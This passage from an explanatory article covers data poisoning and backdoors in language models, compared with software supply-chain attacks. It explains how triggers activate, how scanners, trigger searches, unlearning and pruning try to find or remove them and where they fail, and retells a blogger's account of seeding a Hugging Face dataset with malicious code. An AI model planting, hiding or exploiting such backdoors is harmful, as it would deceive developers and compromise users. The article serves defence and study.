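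Most of Olmo's cost comes from pretraining, though, and someone worried about a fine-tuning dataset can start from a published base model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and an H100 performs around 400 trillion operations a second in practice. Three passes over 100,000 records of 500 tokens each, with an 8-billion-weight model, would then take about five hours on one processor and cost $10. Three passes over a mixture as large as Rufus-Air's would take about 4,500 processor-hours and cost $9,000.

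At those prices, a developer can afford to retrain a model, but an exact copy of a poisoned model would also be poisoned. It is more useful to train one model with the suspect dataset and one without it, then compare how they behave. This comparison would miss a backdoor if none of the test questions contained its trigger.

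## How compromises are noticed and withdrawn

Slow logins exposed the xz backdoor, and an unexplained warning exposed the event-stream attack. A model with a learned backdoor gives no such signs because it performs the same calculations as a clean model, with slightly different weights, so any symptom has to appear in its answers.

### Symptoms of a poisoned model

Ordinary quality tests reveal little about whether a model has a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. On four general tests, their average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of that of models fine-tuned without the poison. Scores changed by up to 10% on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They fell in models taught to stop refusing harmful requests and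 rose in models taught to be negative. But a developer would need a clean version of the model to see the change, and a harmless change in the training data might also shift the scores.

Accidental activation is a more promising clue. The event-stream payload decrypted only in a project with one exact description, but in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that part of a model's trigger is often enough to activate its backdoor. In their smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Hughes and colleagues tied a backdoor to phrases for Joe Biden, and in one model the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it in up to 97% of tests.

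A teapot model might therefore quack at a green teapot, and a user would probably report it. But few users would notice an occasional security flaw in generated code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the model further to ignore near misses.

Symptoms may also appear late. Many developers of large models update their training data only every few months or once a year, according to 0din's *Poison in the Pipeline*, and then test the new model before releasing it. A poisoned row might therefore remain in a company's files for months before anyone uses a model trained on it.

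### Searching a trained model for its trigger

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor without waiting for symptoms. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, trigger included.
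2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs as candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers to other questions.

Leaving out some small corrections, the score in the third step is an average over the questions of

γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it reads the question, H measures how varied its possible answers are, and D measures how probable its usual answer remains. A low score is suspicious. With a working trigger, the model tends to process the trigger separately from the question, settle on a narrow range of answers, and abandon what it would normally have written.

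The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when they saw the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that it could scan a whole hub. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them roughly one time in 20. On a hub with 3 million models, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would mean about 30,000 false alarms.

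The last step also used a different measure for each kind of backdoor. For the fixed sentence, the scanner looked for answers that had become alike, and for insecure code, it ran a program that finds security flaws. Detecting another behavior might require a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it can't examine a model that users reach only through a company's servers.

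Memorization may help less when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor. The paper tested only the sampling idea, without the rest of Microsoft's scanner.

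Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search. They assumed that the defender knows which behavior to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Methods that construct a trigger from scratch never found the real one. Instead they found jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

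A real defender would not have the trigger on the list. Finding a trigger like "purple teapot" by trying every pair of 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates. Triggers based on meaning are harder still to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed them in simple demonstration models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones.

These detection rates may also be too optimistic for a lightly poisoned dataset. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that a detector's success depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model on the poisoned data. In most of the ToxScreen models, 10% of the training data was poisoned, compared with 0.25% in the earlier example of 250 rows in 100,000.

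Recovering even one trigger could be very useful, because anyone could then search public datasets for it and perhaps find where the poison came from.

### How software is recalled

Removing a bad release from a registry stops new installations but doesn't remove the copies people already have. The registry or a security organization therefore publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions and the remedy, usually with an identifier such as a CVE number. GitLab's *Critical severity vulnerability that affects event-stream and flatmap-stream* names event-stream 3.3.6 as the release that added the malicious package. It tells users to go back to version 3.3.4 or move to the latest 4.x, and to remove flatmap-stream.

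Few of the affected developers had chosen flatmap-stream themselves, but a lockfile also records indirect dependencies. A program can compare a project's lockfile or SBOM with published advisories and warn the developer about a package they have never heard of. The developer then installs a safe version and rebuilds. This doesn't undo what the malware has already done, so anyone whose keys it stole must also revoke them.

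A warning helps only if people act on it. Nguyen and colleagues searched the code of public projects for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22%) in at least one project. Other people had fine-tuned the flagged models into 419 new ones. None of the common ways developers used the models included checking where the model came from. Many of the flags concern a risky file format and don't prove an attack, so some of these developers may have seen the warning and accepted the risk.

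### Recalling a dataset

If somebody discovers the 50 teapot records and the hub deletes the dataset, new users can no longer download it from there. But the records remain on the machines of people who already downloaded the dataset, in any mixtures that include them, and in the weights of models trained on those mixtures.

The next step would be an advisory. The database that Nguyen and colleagues used covers models. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes PoisonGPT, a model that a security company rigged in 2023 to spread a falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the model after just over 40 downloads. But news reports don't list affected versions in a form that a program can check, and no widely used advisory system appears to list poisoned datasets that way.

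Security companies partly fill the gap for malware. When HiddenLayer exposed the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, it published a list of related repositories and instructions for people who had run the files. After a similar notice about a dataset, each developer would still have to work out which of their models had used it.

The two main formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already record this. SPDX added a dataset profile in version 3.0, released in April 2024. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the profile records a dataset's sources, how its curators collected and processed it, its intended uses and its known risks. CycloneDX has supported machine-learning inventories since version 1.5. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to list the data used to train and test a model. According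 to Morgan Lewis, the G7 guidance calls for file hashes as well as the origins of datasets.

Far less of the information is available. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, using the information their publishers had put on the hub. Only 38,542 (39%) named any dataset. Searching the other 61% for the teapot dataset would find nothing, even if a model had used it. An inventory that names a dataset may still omit some of that dataset's sources.

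The researchers made these inventories themselves, so the study can't show how many developers keep or check one, and there seems to be no public count. Companies may have better private records, but those don't help outsiders who use their models.

### Retraining and unlearning

A developer who learns that a model was trained on the teapot dataset can go back to a checkpoint from before that stage of training and retrain without it. By the earlier estimates, fine-tuning again would cost between $10 and $9,000 in processor time, and the developer would also have to test the new model. If the poison entered during pretraining, retraining could cost millions of dollars.

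Retraining also fails if unidentified poisoned examples remain in the data, because they will plant the trigger again, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. Dropping the whole dataset is therefore safer than deleting only the known bad rows, and the developer must also check the other datasets in the mixture for copies.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, but one that published the weights can only ask people to stop using them. Anyone who fine-tuned those weights has to repeat the work on the replacement.

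Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen examples from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the poisoned examples by making their recorded answers less probable. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) shows why gradient ascent can leave the trigger working.

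Suppose a model sorts news into four categories, and a trigger makes it choose "Sports" with probability p. Each step of gradient ascent lowers the score for "Sports" in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other category's score in proportion to its probability, so the second most likely category gains the most. The trigger may then make the model label every article "Business", and the model would still pass a test that checks only whether the trigger produces "Sports".

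Chapagain and colleagues instead give the model pairs of inputs that differ only in the trigger, and train it to respond to both the same way. The teapot model, for example, would be trained to give the same answer to a cooking question with or without a purple teapot. They report that the method reduces the trigger's effect more than earlier methods. However, it requires knowing or reconstructing the trigger, and they tested it only on models that sort text into categories.

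The wider evidence on unlearning is mixed. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) cites experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the planted behavior, even when the researchers gave them only poisoned examples to forget. *DUP* (2025) reports success across several kinds of model and attack, but its method must first identify the poisoned examples correctly.

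Cutting away parts of the network does not reliably remove backdoors either. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads (components that relate words to one another) from models with an anti-refusal backdoor, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. At the most severe level of cutting, they worked more often than before, although the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

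### Waiting before adopting a new version

Since recalls are slow and incomplete, a developer may prefer to let others try a new release first. They can set a waiting period, or cooldown, so that their package manager ignores any version younger than, say, seven days. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten attacks on software packages and found that eight had lasted less than a week. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider) gives the example of the August 2025 attack on Nx, a set of build tools. The attacker published malicious versions at 22:32 UTC, someone alerted npm at 02:44 the next day, and npm removed them within an hour.

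Two alternatives to npm's package manager, pnpm and Yarn, added a waiting-period setting in September 2025, according to *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Willison, 2026), a note on Nesbitt's article. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) recommends a one-week wait because most developers have little need for anything newer. Semgrep sells security tools, but its claim that companies now catch many attacks within hours or days fits the ChainDrop and Nx cases.

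*On Dependency Cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) questions whether waiting to install new releases is effective and objects that it delays fixes for security flaws that attackers may already be using. Exempting security fixes from the wait, as GitHub's update tool does, reduces this problem.

Scanners can check a new release for malware while everyone else waits to update. In a Hacker News discussion that included eranation, one commenter quoted the worry that people had discovered a recent attack only because many of them had updated, and replied that researchers at Socket, which sells automatic scanning, had reportedly found it. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged ChainDrop within minutes, which supports that reply.

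But Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* notes that such tools catch a malicious package only if someone has written a rule for what the attacker does. A week's wait would not have been enough for xz, which took 34 days to expose, or event-stream, which took 46. A commenter on *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* makes the same point about maintainers who turn malicious, since they can hide an attack until someone becomes suspicious.

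Waiting before using a new release protects users much more when someone is checking it for attacks. In a simple model, an attack has the same chance of discovery every day. If discovery takes one day on average, a seven-day wait avoids 99.9% of attacks. If it takes two years on average, the same wait avoids about 1%.

Poisoned datasets are probably much closer to the second case, because no company is known to check new instruction datasets for harmful answers the way StepSecurity checks packages for malware. Waiting could still help if an account is stolen, since the real owner might notice an unexpected change. It could also give someone time to find code that attacks the loader.

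### The dataset that reportedly stayed up for six months

*I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, published in May 2026, describes what can happen when nobody checks a shared dataset. Its author reports uploading a dataset called code-instruct-cleaned-v2 in October 2025, with 1,000 ordinary pieces of Python code and 50 malicious ones. The description and tags imitated those of a popular dataset. By the author's count, people downloaded it 2,400 times in six months, with a peak of 720 in January. The author then reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it within 48 hours but said it had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it.

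All of this comes from one person's account. The story appears on a personal blog, and a copy submitted to Hacker News carries the name of a news site called Vechron. The dataset's page is gone, the article's picture of it is an AI-generated mockup, and Hugging Face does not seem to have responded publicly.

Even if the story is true, it doesn't show that the attack worked. The author didn't test the backdoor in a deployed model and doesn't know whether anyone else trained on the data. The trigger is also confused, because it activates the finished program rather than the model. In the sample code, the function `run_command` runs its second argument as a command if that argument contains a certain comment. The model might write this harmful function whenever a user asks for something similar, even without a secret phrase in the request.

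The article makes two mistakes about Hugging Face. It says that loading a dataset runs code by default, but Hugging Face had dropped loading scripts three months before the upload. It also reports finding no way to preview rows. Hugging Face has a viewer for this, though *securecode audit fixes* mentions that it had failed on two of three coding datasets.

The author's suggestion that users look at ten random rows is still sensible. If 50 of 1,050 rows are bad, a random sample of ten has a 39% chance of including at least one bad row, and a sample of 50 has a 92% chance. The author thinks a reviewer would recognize the malicious code in 30 seconds.
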